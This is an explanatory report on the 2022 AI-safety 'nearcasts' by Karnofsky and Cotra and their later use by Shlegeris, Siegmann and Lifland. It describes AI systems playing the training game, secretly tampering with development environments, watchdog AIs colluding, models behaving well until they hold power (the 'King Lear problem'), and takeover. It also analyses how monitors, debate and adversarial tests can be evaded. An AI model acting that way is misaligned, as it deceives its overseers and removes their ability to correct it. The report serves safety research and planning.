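# How the 2022 AI safety nearcasts influenced short-timeline plans, 2022 to 2026

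## What nearcasting was and what it assumed in 2022

Nearcasting is a way of planning for advanced AI. The planner assumes that the technology arrives soon, in a world much like today's, and works out what the people in charge should do, and only then considers how a later or stranger future would change the answer. Holden Karnofsky introduced the word on 25 August 2022 in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had given OpenAI 30 million dollars, and had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell.

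Karnofsky wanted to plan for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by automating most research. He called AI that could automate research PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it this century, and saw a more than 10 percent chance that it would arrive within about 15 years.

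Karnofsky's main worry was misaligned AI, or AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such goals can arise from ordinary training, without anyone instructing the system to do harm. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that disaster was likely by default if the methods of the time led directly to powerful enough systems, even with well-meaning developers.

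People with short timelines believe that AI able to replace top researchers may arrive within a few years. The planners of 2022 took that possibility seriously without expecting it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5 percent and thought 15 to 30 years plausible. She and Karnofsky assumed a short timeline as a simplification, but some later forecasters and planners come close to expecting one. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

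### The method and the case for it

Karnofsky's initial problem was that he believed AI might make this the most important century in history but could name few actions that would clearly help. Slowing AI development, for example, helps if the main danger is carelessness but may do harm if the main danger is that a worse actor develops it first. A grant-maker who cannot tell which danger is greater does not know what to fund, and arguments about a technology that might be decades away seldom settle the question.

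In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) defined nearcasting as "trying to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI" on the assumption that the key events happen in "a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's". One version of this assumption is that developers build transformative AI soon, using methods that AI laboratories already favour.

He took the word from nowcasting, and his example was the election "now-cast" of FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's polling site. A now-cast estimates who would win if the vote took place today. That is easier than forecasting the real election, because the forecaster can ignore everything that may happen before polling day. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2016), in *Going for the headlines*, pointed out that the magazine Salon had confused the two in July 2016, when it reported that Silver's forecast had Donald Trump winning.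 Salon had used the now-cast, while Silver's forecast for November still had Trump behind, at about 40 percent. Reading a nearcast as a prediction of when AI will arrive is a similar mistake.

The analogy with nowcasting is loose in two ways. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI today was "a bit much", so he assumed only a world similar to today's. One commenter on the post also objected that nowcasting had earned its reputation through a record of checked forecasts, which AI strategy lacks. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's reasons for the exercise, which he himself called speculative.

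One reason he valued nearcasts was that they gave planners a starting point. Once planners know what they would do if transformative AI came tomorrow, they can ask how the real future will differ and which of their answers would change.

He also thought that nearcasting directs attention to the cases with the highest stakes. If transformative AI comes very soon, the world will have changed little by then, so the assumptions will be roughly true. Those cases would also surprise most people and leave the least time to react, so preparing for them is most valuable. This is a strong reason to study such a future even if its probability is only 5 or 10 percent, but it isn't evidence that the future is likely.

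The last benefit Karnofsky named was a sort of feedback loop. People who repeat the exercise every year or so can watch their conclusions change as the world changes. He expected to learn more from this than from endlessly refining one plan for a date 30 years off, though he would not call the loop "great" or even "good". His modesty was justified. A repeated nearcast shows how the advice changes with circumstances, but not whether the advice was good, because Magma is hypothetical and nobody can observe what happens when it follows the advice.

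His main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, while most trustworthy knowledge came from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects later, and ranked the method far below good natural science. He went ahead because the stakes were enormous and few people were doing the work. He also doubted that much could be concluded from the record of past futurists, since most of them never attached probabilities to their predictions. He suggested that planners learn to tell robust themes from details. For example, one can reasonably predict that the world will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

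### The situation Karnofsky assumed

Karnofsky then described one nearcast in particular, and later planners kept, altered or discarded its assumptions one at a time.

- A single company leads the field. Karnofsky called it Magma, a name he took from Cotra. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, explained that he concentrated on one laboratory "purely for convenience" and would say largely the same things about others.
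- Transformative AI is near, and Magma's leaders know it. They have good reason to think that they can build something like PASTA within about a year, and they have not already done so by accident.
- Magma trains its systems by human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT, Cotra's name for training one model on many kinds of work by rewarding what human judges approve.
- Magma can afford some delay. It can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without a competitor releasing a similar and less safe one in the meantime. Magma might owe this lead to better funding, algorithms or staff, or its closest rivals might simply be as cautious as Magma is.
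- Little else has changed. Researchers may have improved on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, but models still learn by trial and error and nobody can say much about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, yet it does not fully automate research, and the world economy is growing by less than 30 percent a year, a threshold roughly ten times its actual rate.

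Much of the scenario depends on the length of Magma's lead. With no lead, any delay would leave the decision to a competitor and advice to be careful would be nearly useless, while an unlimited lead would let Magma wait until it was sure. With a limited lead, the company faces both what Karnofsky called action risk, the danger of deploying its own misaligned AI, and inaction risk, the danger that someone less careful deploys theirs first. In a footnote to his *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, he explained that the lead time covers only the wait before anyone else could match Magma's first transformative systems. Magma might use those systems to stay ahead for longer, so the whole story need not end within two years. The same analysis also introduces an imagined international agency called IAIA.

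Karnofsky acknowledged a tension between two of his assumptions, that the world has barely changed and that transformative AI is a year away. Together they imply a very fast transition, which writers on AI call a fast takeoff. Karnofsky expected a faster transition than the vast majority of people imagine, but not quite as fast as his setup implies, and he named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ.

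Karnofsky kept the setup because it is easier to think about. A company with one very powerful system has to make one large decision about whether to deploy it. In a slower transition, the company might decide many times a year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the products already on sale. Karnofsky hoped to understand the single decision first and then extend the analysis to the long series. This choice makes the nearcast less useful to a company whose risk builds up through many small releases, none of which seems like the point at which to stop.

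### How HFDT works

In Cotra's scenario, Magma trains one model, called Alex, in several stages to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. For simplicity, she assumes that Alex receives an image of the screen and answers with a keystroke.

1. Magma trains Alex to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. This gives the model broad knowledge.
2. Magma trains Alex to imitate what a person would do in a given situation. The examples might come from recordings of the screens and keyboards of Magma's own employees.
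3. Magma turns to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. Alex works through episodes, each a chain of observations and actions, and some steps bring a reward. Training pushes Alex to make the total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … as large as possible up to the end of the episode. Each r is a reward, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less.
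4. Magma varies the tasks widely: mathematical puzzles, games, software, factual questions, business advice. People judge most of the results. Where a score will do, as in chess, they may let the score decide.
5. Magma's staff look for bad behaviour. When they find some, they change the training examples or the rewards, train again, and test Alex on fresh opportunities to misbehave.
6. Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research, and goes on training them on the results.

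HFDT needed no new invention in 2022. Developers had already used prediction to train GPT-3, imitation to begin training the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and human feedback to teach models to follow instructions. Cotra thought that a team with the right network, enough computing power and enough money for human judges could have begun at once. Only the scale of the model and the range and difficulty of the tasks would be new. She therefore treated HFDT as the natural guess for how transformative AI would be trained if it arrived soon.

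### Why Cotra expected a takeover by default

Cotra argued that this path, without specific countermeasures, would more likely than not end with AI systems seizing control from humanity. Her claim depends on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that HFDT scales far enough to produce transformative AI, and that companies make only a "naive" safety effort, which removes only visible everyday misbehaviour. She found it plausible that HFDT would scale. She adopted the other two assumptions to see what would happen without better precautions, and did not claim they were true.

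She reasons that a model able to do frontier research would know that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works, and what its judges like and overlook. Because judges make mistakes, honest answers sometimes earn less reward. She imagines the Catholic Church of the 1400s training Alex and asking it how the solar system works. A true answer would score worse than a false one. Alex therefore gets the most reward by what she calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the judges and departing from their intentions wherever that increases its reward.

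Better judging does not remove the incentive to play the game. Suppose Magma improves its judging so that honesty earns full reward in 990 of every 1,000 situations. A model that is always honest still loses a little reward in the other ten, while a model that plays the game loses none. Even if Magma fixed all 1,000, the two would only earn equal rewards.

In the laboratory this does limited harm, but after deployment the incentives change. Let H be the reward that Alex can expect from continuing to serve people, W the reward after a successful seizure of control, and L the reward after a failed attempt. An attempt has the higher expected reward once its chance of success exceeds (H − L)/(W − L). W is larger than H because a system in charge of its own rewards can set them to the maximum. The chance of success rises as millions of copies improve their own software and hardware while people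 lose track of what the copies are doing. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it heavily, L falls and the threshold rises, but it stays below 1, so Alex learns to wait until an attempt is more likely to succeed. Cotra adds that a system with some goal other than reward would probably reach the same point, since most goals are easier to pursue without human control.

Some people Cotra spoke to thought that training might produce honest models anyway, because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy, even if it scores slightly worse. Much of the disagreement depends on this point, and neither side could settle it by argument. Cotra replies that a plan would be fragile if it relied on training being strong enough to produce a scientist but too weak to find an obvious way of scoring higher. Experiments didn't help much more in 2022. Models often found unintended ways to earn reward,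 but the cases were mostly harmless and easy to correct, so worried and unworried researchers cited the same ones. The decisive test would give a model a real chance to take over, so nobody can run it safely.

Cotra was not confident even in her conditional claim, and she did not think the Alex story was the most likely future. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and years of deployment with no sharp line between the laboratory and the outside world. She thought her argument would carry over to such a future, with the important exception that models almost as capable as Alex might help people supervise Alex. She doubted that this would be easy to turn into a working strategy, though later plans rely on it heavily.

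Karnofsky's nearcast keeps Cotra's assumption that AI is trained with human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), and the danger she derived from it, but drops the racing and the naive safety effort. In his version, the AI company Magma knows about the problem and has some months to act on it.

### Telling influence from likeness

The 2022 nearcasts shared three features worth tracing in later plans. The planners named a hypothetical developer and gave it advice. They assumed it would use the training methods of 2022. They also set out its decisions step by step, covering what it should do before and after it has a safe and powerful system.

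Some of these habits are better evidence of influence than others. Anyone who expects transformative AI within three years will probably assume present training methods, whether or not they have read Karnofsky. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes several possible paths, including one where general AI arrives in a world "pretty similar to our own". That is very close to Karnofsky's premise, but the similarity does not show where the idea came from. The name Magma is stronger evidence because it is arbitrary. A planner who uses it almost certainly got it from Cotra or Karnofsky, though it is impossible to tell which from the name alone.

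A documented link is a citation, a reused name, a shared author or an acknowledged influence. A citation may be a courtesy, but a shared author proves that the later planner knew the earlier work. An acknowledged influence is the strongest evidence. For example, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, opened the talk *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* by saying that he was "cribbing heavily" from Karnofsky's deployment analysis, while disagreeing with parts of it. Without such evidence, this report counts a similar plan only as a resemblance.

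The distinction matters most for written scenarios, because one of the best known is older than nearcasting. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described a possible future of AI year by year and was published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before Karnofsky's post. It used real companies such as OpenAI and Google, not an invented one like Karnofsky's Magma. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, his introduction, which Manuel copied in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began with that earlier piece. There is documented input from Kokotajlo to Karnofsky, who thanked him for comments on drafts of the deployment analysis.

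## What the 2022 nearcasts told the developer to do

On 29 August 2022, four days after he introduced nearcasting, Karnofsky published his advice to Magma on keeping its AI under control. He followed it with a second nearcast on when and how to deploy that AI. The advice on control grew out of conversations with Cotra, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, and Karnofsky credited Christiano and Shulman with a large part of the content. Researchers had already proposed many of the techniques, so a later plan that lists the same ones may owe nothing to Karnofsky. His own contribution was mostly to apply them to one company with a deadline.

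Magma has to weigh action risk, the danger from its own AI, against inaction risk, the danger from a less careful rival's AI. Karnofsky thought that a misaligned system might not need much to take control. With free access to the internet, it could exploit security holes, copy itself until its numbers rivalled the human population, and find people to act for it. Refusing to build such a system would not remove the danger, because a less careful rival could still build one. So Karnofsky gave Magma two aims, to lower the odds that someone less cautious causes a catastrophe and to avoid causing one itself.

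### What safe AI would be for

A company that stops developing AI can do little about its rivals, but one with safe and powerful AI has several options. Karnofsky described five uses for such AI.

- Defence. Aligned systems could patch the security holes that misaligned ones would exploit, and Magma could offer governments and companies tools for spotting dangerous activity. If aligned systems worked throughout the economy, misaligned ones would also have to compete with them for money and influence.
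- Alignment research. AI could speed up work on making stronger AI safe. A big enough success would nearly eliminate action risk, and Magma could share the methods with competitors, which would reduce inaction risk too.
- Coordination. AI could help to design monitoring that lets companies and governments check on one another without exposing trade secrets.
- Enforcement. In partnership with a government or an international body, Magma could supply AI that detects breaches of the rules on AI, or even AI for military use. Karnofsky noted that this brings many concerns of its own.
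- Advice. AI might think of a better plan, such as a workable scheme for slowing the race and a convincing case for it.

Defence works only if Magma's safe systems, with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful in total as the unsafe systems that others deploy. Since others keep improving their systems, defence only gives Magma time to build a stronger system that is still safe. Karnofsky expected that there could be many such rounds.

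### The properties Magma should train for

Karnofsky named four properties that would make a system safe enough for these uses. The most ambitious is value alignment, which means that the AI pursues the objectives people would want it to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and how it was reasoning. Nobody knows how to test for this, because people don't know what they would want if they understood much more.

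Karnofsky defined honesty, a more modest aim, roughly as giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. Before following an AI's plan, Magma could ask the AI whether the plan would leave a particular person safe, well informed and free from unusual manipulation. Honest answers would rule out many routes to a takeover.

A corrigible AI lets people alter it or shut it down, and a legible one helps them follow its reasoning. Karnofsky illustrates legibility with a request for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available. An illegible AI might return baffling software and step-by-step orders for factory workers, with the assurance that its instructions have worked before. A legible AI would explain the engineering well enough for a human team to design the panel themselves.

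All four properties are hard to train for because, as Cotra argued, judges can reward only what looks right to them. Karnofsky saw no method that would clearly and reliably produce any of the four. He advised Magma to train for at least the naive version of each, meaning what looks like the property to the most sophisticated supervisors available, and to add other precautions.

### Training and testing, with one example

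A coding task illustrates those precautions. Someone describes a program in ordinary language and the AI writes it. Magma runs automatic tests, and human judges check that the code is readable and does only what they wanted. They can also ask the AI what will happen when they run the code. If the code looks right but quietly corrupts the development environment, the program may appear to perform better than it does. If nobody notices, the AI earns a higher reward, and training strengthens its habit of looking for tricks that the judges will miss.

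Karnofsky grouped Magma's responses under four headings, beginning with accurate reinforcement, which means giving rewards that match what the AI really did. Magma could cut the program into pieces small enough for a judge to check reliably, and train another AI to imitate the judges and save them time. It could have one AI argue that the code is safe and another argue that it isn't, and have a person decide between them. It could also look inside the model for signs of dishonesty, or put a lot of effort into each judgement. To make up for the tampering it still misses, Magma could use "skewed reinforcement", an especially heavy penalty for the kinds of misbehaviour that are hardest to detect.

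Even perfect rewards wouldn't determine how the AI behaves in situations unlike its training. The most important of these is a real opportunity to seize control, which Magma can't safely stage. Karnofsky called this problem out-of-distribution robustness, and his main suggestion was adversarial training, in which Magma would search for inputs that tempt the AI to misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour. For example, the coding AI might face many tasks in which tampering looks easy, rewarding and undetectable. In an extreme version, Magma would let an AI take complete control of its own reward signal for a while, and then train that behaviour out. Ideally, the AI would learn to treat any apparent opportunity to misbehave as a probable trap.

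Karnofsky was very unsure how much this would help. In a footnote he imagined five rounds, each aimed at the worst 1 percent of cases from the round before. In one sense, Magma would then have dealt with cases as rare as 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The risk in deployment could still be much higher, since the real world offers opportunities that no round included. A capable AI might also work out that it met traps only in training and that deployment is real. Karnofsky would worry much less if researchers achieved what Christiano called relaxed adversarial training, in which they simulate the effect of an input they cannot produce. For instance, they might find out how GPT-3 would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had such a proof in 2022. Magma could then simulate a genuine chance of takeover in the same way.

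Magma can also remove opportunities for misbehavior, which Karnofsky called preventing exploits. If the coding AI cannot alter the development environment, it is never rewarded for trying, so training never reinforces tampering. The same goes for hacking, manipulating staff and secret communication between AIs. Karnofsky suggested keeping some systems off the internet during training. He wanted supervisors to know the persuasion techniques that work as well for false claims as for true ones, and he wanted Magma to watch for employees in key positions who were vulnerable to blackmail. He also preferred asking an AI for a readable guide to developing a technology, which people and other AIs could check, to having it do the whole job.

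Under the last heading, testing and threat assessment, Magma would re-examine some code that its normal process had passed as safe, with 100 times the usual effort. It might recheck work from early in training with AI help that had not existed at the time. If this audit uncovers the hidden tampering, Karnofsky would have Magma conclude that its methods are failing, look for fundamental improvements and warn other developers. The naive safety effort that Cotra described would only penalise the tampering and carry on.

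For the same reason, he saw a case for keeping some methods out of training altogether. If Magma rewards internal states that look honest, it may teach its AI to disguise them. Magma is more likely to find a problem if it inspects those states only in tests, because the AI will have had no reason to hide anything in them.

Another test offers the AI a reward for revealing that it wants control. Magma commits to spending 10 million dollars on a virtual world and then shutting down both the world and the AI, whatever happens. Magma expects the AI to help some weaker systems there, but the AI can seize the whole environment. Since seizing it carries no penalty, an AI that wants control has reason to do so, and that would warn Magma. The AI might still behave well in the hope that some later AI will take over the real world and repay it, but Karnofsky thought this a fairly unattractive gamble.

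He also proposed experiments on weaker systems to learn how misbehaviour varies with the size of the model, the accuracy of supervision and the severity of penalties. He hoped these would yield something like "scaling laws for alignment". A separate team would continually estimate the odds of catastrophe, drawing on server logs, staff interviews and perhaps professional forecasters.

### The tools, and the problem of AIs that check AIs

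Several of these measures rely on tools that barely existed in 2022. One is the ability to read and change a model's internal state. Karnofsky expected moderate progress on this. A complete success, in which researchers turn a model into clean, editable code, could make up for failures elsewhere.

Magma could also build deliberately limited systems, such as ones with little information about their own situation, or "myopic" ones that optimize only for results in the immediate future. In process-based training, judges reward a plan based on whether it makes sense to them, regardless of how it turns out. A coding AI trained this way would earn no extra reward for corrupting the development environment, though it could still earn some by fooling whoever reads its plan.

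Karnofsky regarded "AI checks and balances" as central. Magma would run many AIs with different abilities and incentives and have them inspect one another. A watchdog AI might read the code, and perhaps the coding AI's internal state, and explain to people where the tampering is. It would not have to be smarter than people overall, as long as it had the unusual abilities that let the coding AI find the trick, and a similar model is likely to have them.

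This can go wrong in two main ways. If the watchdog reports tampering and the coding AI denies it, a person must decide between them, and the more convincing argument may not be the true one. Or the watchdog may see the tampering and keep quiet because it expects AIs to run the world one day and reward it. Karnofsky called this advanced collusion and considered it a major open question. Either problem could also appear after the arrangement had worked for years.

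Karnofsky suggested that Magma make its watchdogs different from one another. It could withhold random facts from some and give others more computing power. It could penalise some heavily for false alarms and others for missing a fault. Differences in knowledge and goals would make it harder for the AIs to coordinate. A single warning from a very reliable watchdog might be enough to act on, while warnings from many unreliable ones would at least be a reason for caution. Karnofsky didn't think the arrangement had to be perfect, since even a small rise in the odds of detection could make deception much less worthwhile.

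All of this is meant to keep supervision "competitive", so that AIs can rarely or never deceive their supervisors. Magma should therefore move in small steps and never hold an untrusted system vastly more powerful than the ones it trusts. It may need to stop an AI from building a successor that Magma could not supervise. Using AIs to help align stronger AIs became one of the most important ideas in later plans.

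In December 2022, Alex Flint questioned the whole approach in *Response to Holden's alignment plan*. He pointed out that human institutions already use versions of Magma's tools. Managers try to learn what motivates people, forbid complicated relationships they cannot govern, and set up review boards. Yet he argued that institutions, taken together, have raised the risk of destroying life on Earth. He compared the plan to taking clever new passengers aboard a sinking ship and organising them just like the old ones. In his view, the field first needs a theory of trustworthiness.

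Flint is right that checks and balances have a mixed record, but the combined effect of all institutions is a poor measure of whether a particular one works, and he allowed that some may reduce risk. Magma would also have powers over its AI workers that no employer has, since it could copy them, rerun their past, place them in a simulated world and perhaps read their thoughts. Flint's objection is strongest against the parts of the plan that depend on human judgement, such as settling disputes between AIs.

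### Deployment in three phases

Karnofsky's second nearcast covers what Magma should do with its systems before and after it trusts them. He assumed that Magma and IAIA, the imagined agency that oversees AI projects, act in good faith and that each believes the other does.

In phase 1, Magma is close to transformative AI but has no system that is both powerful and reliably aligned. Its main job is the alignment work above. It should also invest heavily in security, because thieves may try to steal its models and the models may try to escape. Deals with rivals, which might range from limited collaboration to a full merger, can ease the pressure to race. A rival that owns shares in Magma, for example, has less reason to try to beat it. Karnofsky expected such deals to become easier once Magma was clearly ahead, because in 2022 the companies disagreed widely about which of them would matter.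 Magma should also freely share evidence about the danger and methods for reducing it.

Karnofsky wanted Magma to share information selectively, because instructions for making AI safe often overlap with instructions for making it powerful, and proof that AI is dangerous may also draw attention to what it can do. Magma would publish what mainly helps safety, share riskier knowledge only with cautious developers, and keep its models to itself. He left open how Magma should decide which developers are cautious, which is a serious gap because a company has an interest in judging its competitors careless.

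In phase 2, Magma has a system that is powerful and reliably aligned, while careless developers may still deploy misaligned ones. Magma uses its safe AI for the defensive and research purposes described earlier, and keeps improving it to stay ahead. It might sell security products, search its data for traces of rogue AIs, and restrict some products to countries that accept inspection of their AI projects. It must also guard against misuse, for instance by training its systems to refuse dangerous requests.

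Karnofsky named several ways this could fail. Alignment methods that work at first may stop working on stronger systems. A few dangerous AIs may be able to do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. Careless developers may spend more and pull ahead.

In any of these cases, and even in phase 1, Magma and IAIA might turn to drastic measures, urging governments to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world by any means necessary, including cyberattack and the credible threat of military force. Karnofsky could even imagine Magma deploying a system with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, on the grounds that a rival was about to deploy something worse. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, because anyone in that position is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they go first.

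Phase 3 begins when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. The remaining danger comes from people who use obedient AI to seize power. Magma might then have to back one coalition against others or, if the world is still much as it is now, just help spread the benefits of AI.

The boundary between the early phases is the scheme's weak point, because only Magma's own tests can show that it has reached phase 2. Karnofsky said that the lines between phases could be fuzzy. He disliked talk of "solving" alignment because he expected each more capable system to bring a new alignment problem. He also thought the situation looked much better if Magma's systems passed their key safety tests on the first attempt. An AI that passes after several rounds of correction may only have learned to pass the tests. He promised some stories of how Magma might succeed and later wrote *Success without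 dignity*, which is part of the 2023 debate.

### How likely Magma was to succeed

Karnofsky concluded that the risk was serious but not inevitable, and that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it. He had little sympathy for estimates of the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario that were below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He accepted neither the view that many things must fail before a disaster happens nor the opposing view that many things must go right to prevent one, and he looked for facts that could settle the question.

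If training seldom teaches an AI to play Cotra's training game, the outlook is good almost regardless of everything else, because Magma can find and fix faults in the ordinary way. Karnofsky thought this scenario unlikely, though he knew people who expected it. If AI systems suddenly become far more capable than their supervisors, the outlook is very bad whatever Magma does. Such an AI could propose security improvements that look excellent but contain new holes it can exploit.

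Karnofsky had the impression that most of the people who were surest of failure expected a sudden jump of this kind. The optimists expected small steps, with trusted AI from each step supervising the next. They also argued that a jump need not be fatal, because even if a breakthrough came overnight, Magma could run the new method on less computing power and get a system only slightly stronger than the ones it trusted. Karnofsky found this plausible and knew of no counter-argument.

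Between these extremes, he thought, much depends on whether AI checks and balances work. Even if they do, the process must eventually produce AI that is safe without anyone holding it in check. Otherwise every new generation brings another risk. If each of ten generations carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, for example, Magma would have only about a 60 percent chance of getting through all ten.

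The remaining factor was caution, both Magma's and everyone else's. A careless company would train away each fault it saw and neglect security because its current systems seemed harmless. An early system might then escape and leave back doors for later systems. Some precautions, such as writing a secure operating system, take months however much AI help is available. Karnofsky saw solid hope that the few leading laboratories would all accept significant delays, but he could easily imagine that at least one would not.

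Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland examined the plan in a long reply, after Karnofsky had commented on a draft. They doubted his claim that a small chance of detection would do much to discourage deception. If an AI gains g from an undetected deception, loses N if caught, and is caught with probability p, it expects to lose by deceiving only when N is greater than g(1 − p)/p. Supervisors who believe they catch half of all deceptions would think a penalty just above g is enough, but if they really catch only 5 percent, N must exceed 19g.

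If Magma made every penalty enormous, an AI might do best by attempting nothing useful, because supervisors sometimes mistake good work for deception. So Magma needs to know which deceptions it tends to miss, and it must very rarely punish honest work. Siegmann and Lifland added that skewed reinforcement may fail anyway if the AI does not care about reward in itself. Their argument seriously weakens the case for skewed reinforcement, but not for Karnofsky's audits, which are meant to discover a problem rather than deter it.

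They were also more pessimistic about asking people to judge debates between AIs. The original mathematical case for debate assumed that the judge reasons perfectly. In practice, human debates do not reliably favour the truth, and a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Lifland doubted that process-based systems would stay both safe and useful as they became more advanced. He argued that much expert thinking cannot be split into steps that a weaker judge can check, just as a million chess players rated 1500 could not together beat one rated 2800.

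Siegmann and Lifland wanted Magma to consider a more cooperative plan, in which the leading companies agree in advance to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, no matter who made it. Alignment depends partly on luck, so the most careful company may not end up with the safest system. In their toy model, one company puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival. After testing its own AI, it has a 30 percent chance of concluding that deploying the rival's would be better.

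Lifland estimated a 25 percent chance that Magma avoids an AI catastrophe (range 10 to 50 percent), and Siegmann estimated 56 percent (range 42 to 78 percent). The ranges are where each thought their estimate might move after a few months of full-time work. Lifland was more than 95 percent confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with values good enough to be trusted with the future. He gave 10 percent to an unforeseen theoretical insight and 5 percent to each of three known approaches. Siegmann assumed, for simplicity, that an AI that does what its developers intend would be enough, and saw a 10 to 60 percent chance of getting one without months of special work. Part of the gap between their estimates therefore comes from different ideas of what Magma has to achieve.

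They also asked how much human effort could change the result. Lifland thought that losing half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, would reduce Magma's chance of success by about 3 percent in relative terms, from 25 percent to a little over 24 percent, because success depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Siegmann estimated a relative reduction of 0.4 percent. Both were very unsure of these numbers, but the estimates suggest much less room for improvement than Karnofsky's advice to take the risk more seriously might imply.

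## 2023: nearcasts used to choose research and argue about the odds

Siegmann and Lifland had used the nearcast to quantify Magma's chances, while Buck Shlegeris used it to decide what to work on. He gave *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* as a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2023, and the transcript appeared on 7 June. He credited Karnofsky's deployment analysis and kept the name Magma and the choice between action risk and inaction risk.

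Shlegeris narrowed the period that planners should worry about to one or two critical years, and he saw his job as making them go well. AI would not be very important at the start, but by the end the economy might be doubling every month. He left earlier harms to other people, and he expected that after those years AIs would make so many decisions so quickly that he could no longer help. He admitted that the length of the period was a guess about how fast AI would advance.

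### The simple plan and the improved one

Shlegeris began with a "v0" plan, his guess at what a company trying to make as much money as possible would do if powerful AI were a year away. Its training method is close to Cotra's HFDT, and Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

Shlegeris saw two ways this could end in a takeover even though the model looks good in training. The judges may evaluate it poorly and reward it for manipulating them, as in Cotra's training game. Or they may evaluate everything correctly, but the model still does something catastrophic once it is deployed. Shlegeris called the second the King Lear problem, a name he took from Karnofsky.

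Karnofsky had explained the name "King Lear problem" in the Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. In Shakespeare's play, two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is dividing his kingdom and show their contempt once they have it. Similarly, an AI that wants to avoid being shut down has a reason to behave well for as long as people can still modify it. Karnofsky compared this to Volkswagen's engines, which limited their emissions only during laboratory tests. He guessed that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and examining the device responsible. Neither method transfers easily to AI, because nobody should give a system a real chance to take over the world as a test, and an AI's inner workings are hard to read.

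He distinguished this from the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who hid his doping, in which training teaches an AI to conceal its misconduct. The distinction matters for test design because a thorough audit might catch an AI that is hiding misconduct, but in the Lear case the AI may have done nothing wrong before it gets power, so there may be nothing to find.

Shlegeris's "v1" plan addresses the two failures with two measures from Karnofsky's 2022 advice: AI help for the judges and adversarial training. He thought almost anyone would have come up with the first, and he explained the second by imagining that Lear had announced the handover but secretly kept control for a week. Magma would also check the riskiest decisions more carefully, keep AIs away from jobs like guarding nuclear codes, and train them to report takeover attempts.

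Shlegeris did not guarantee that it would work. Judges with AI help will still miss things, and he thought that in theory the AI has the advantage in staged tests, because spotting a fake is easier than making a convincing one. He also worried about the amount of work involved. He supposed that Magma might need a trillion person-years of AI labour, which he put at 12 times what the world's workers do in a year. Using his own figure of six billion workers, it is about 167 times. The corrected figure strengthens his point, since more labour gives misaligned AIs more opportunities.

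He hoped Magma would get enough useful work out of the AIs before they could sustain a long deception. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had made him more optimistic because it seemed too erratic to keep one up, though he knew this was weak evidence because later systems would be much stronger. He also said that Magma might be fine even if it deployed AIs that wanted to kill people, as long as they failed, though he knew many alignment researchers disagreed. He pointed out that unpopular rulers often survive by making coups hard to organise, and that Magma needs to last only until the work is done. His group, Redwood Research, went on to study safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned.

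### Ranking research by its use to Magma

In the second half of the talk, Shlegeris used the nearcast to evaluate research projects. For each one, he asked why anyone should believe it would improve Magma's plan, and sorted the answers into five classes.

- "Ready to go" techniques already work, and Magma would use them tomorrow. His example was OpenAI's work on training AIs to point out faults in the output of other AIs.
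- "Worst-case" techniques would work whatever the facts about AI turn out to be, if researchers could finish them. He thought most of the value here came from the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's organisation.
- "Gain of function" research tries to produce models that misbehave in the ways people fear. It yields no safety technique, but it gives researchers a real failure on which to test their remedies.
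- "Low-hanging fruit" is cheap and looks relevant. Collin Burns's attempt to find what a model believes by examining its internal activity took, by Shlegeris's account, one graduate student a few months.
- "Big if true" research, such as work on reading a model's internal states, would be wonderful if it succeeded. Shlegeris thought it would be no use to Magma if the company had to align a powerful system the next day.

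The ranking depends on how much time is left. Shlegeris expected gain-of-function work to succeed eventually, which would make quick experiments much more valuable because researchers could see which tricks fixed a real failure. He expected worst-case and big-if-true projects to run out of time. A planner with a short timeline would therefore move money from deep theory to quick experiments.

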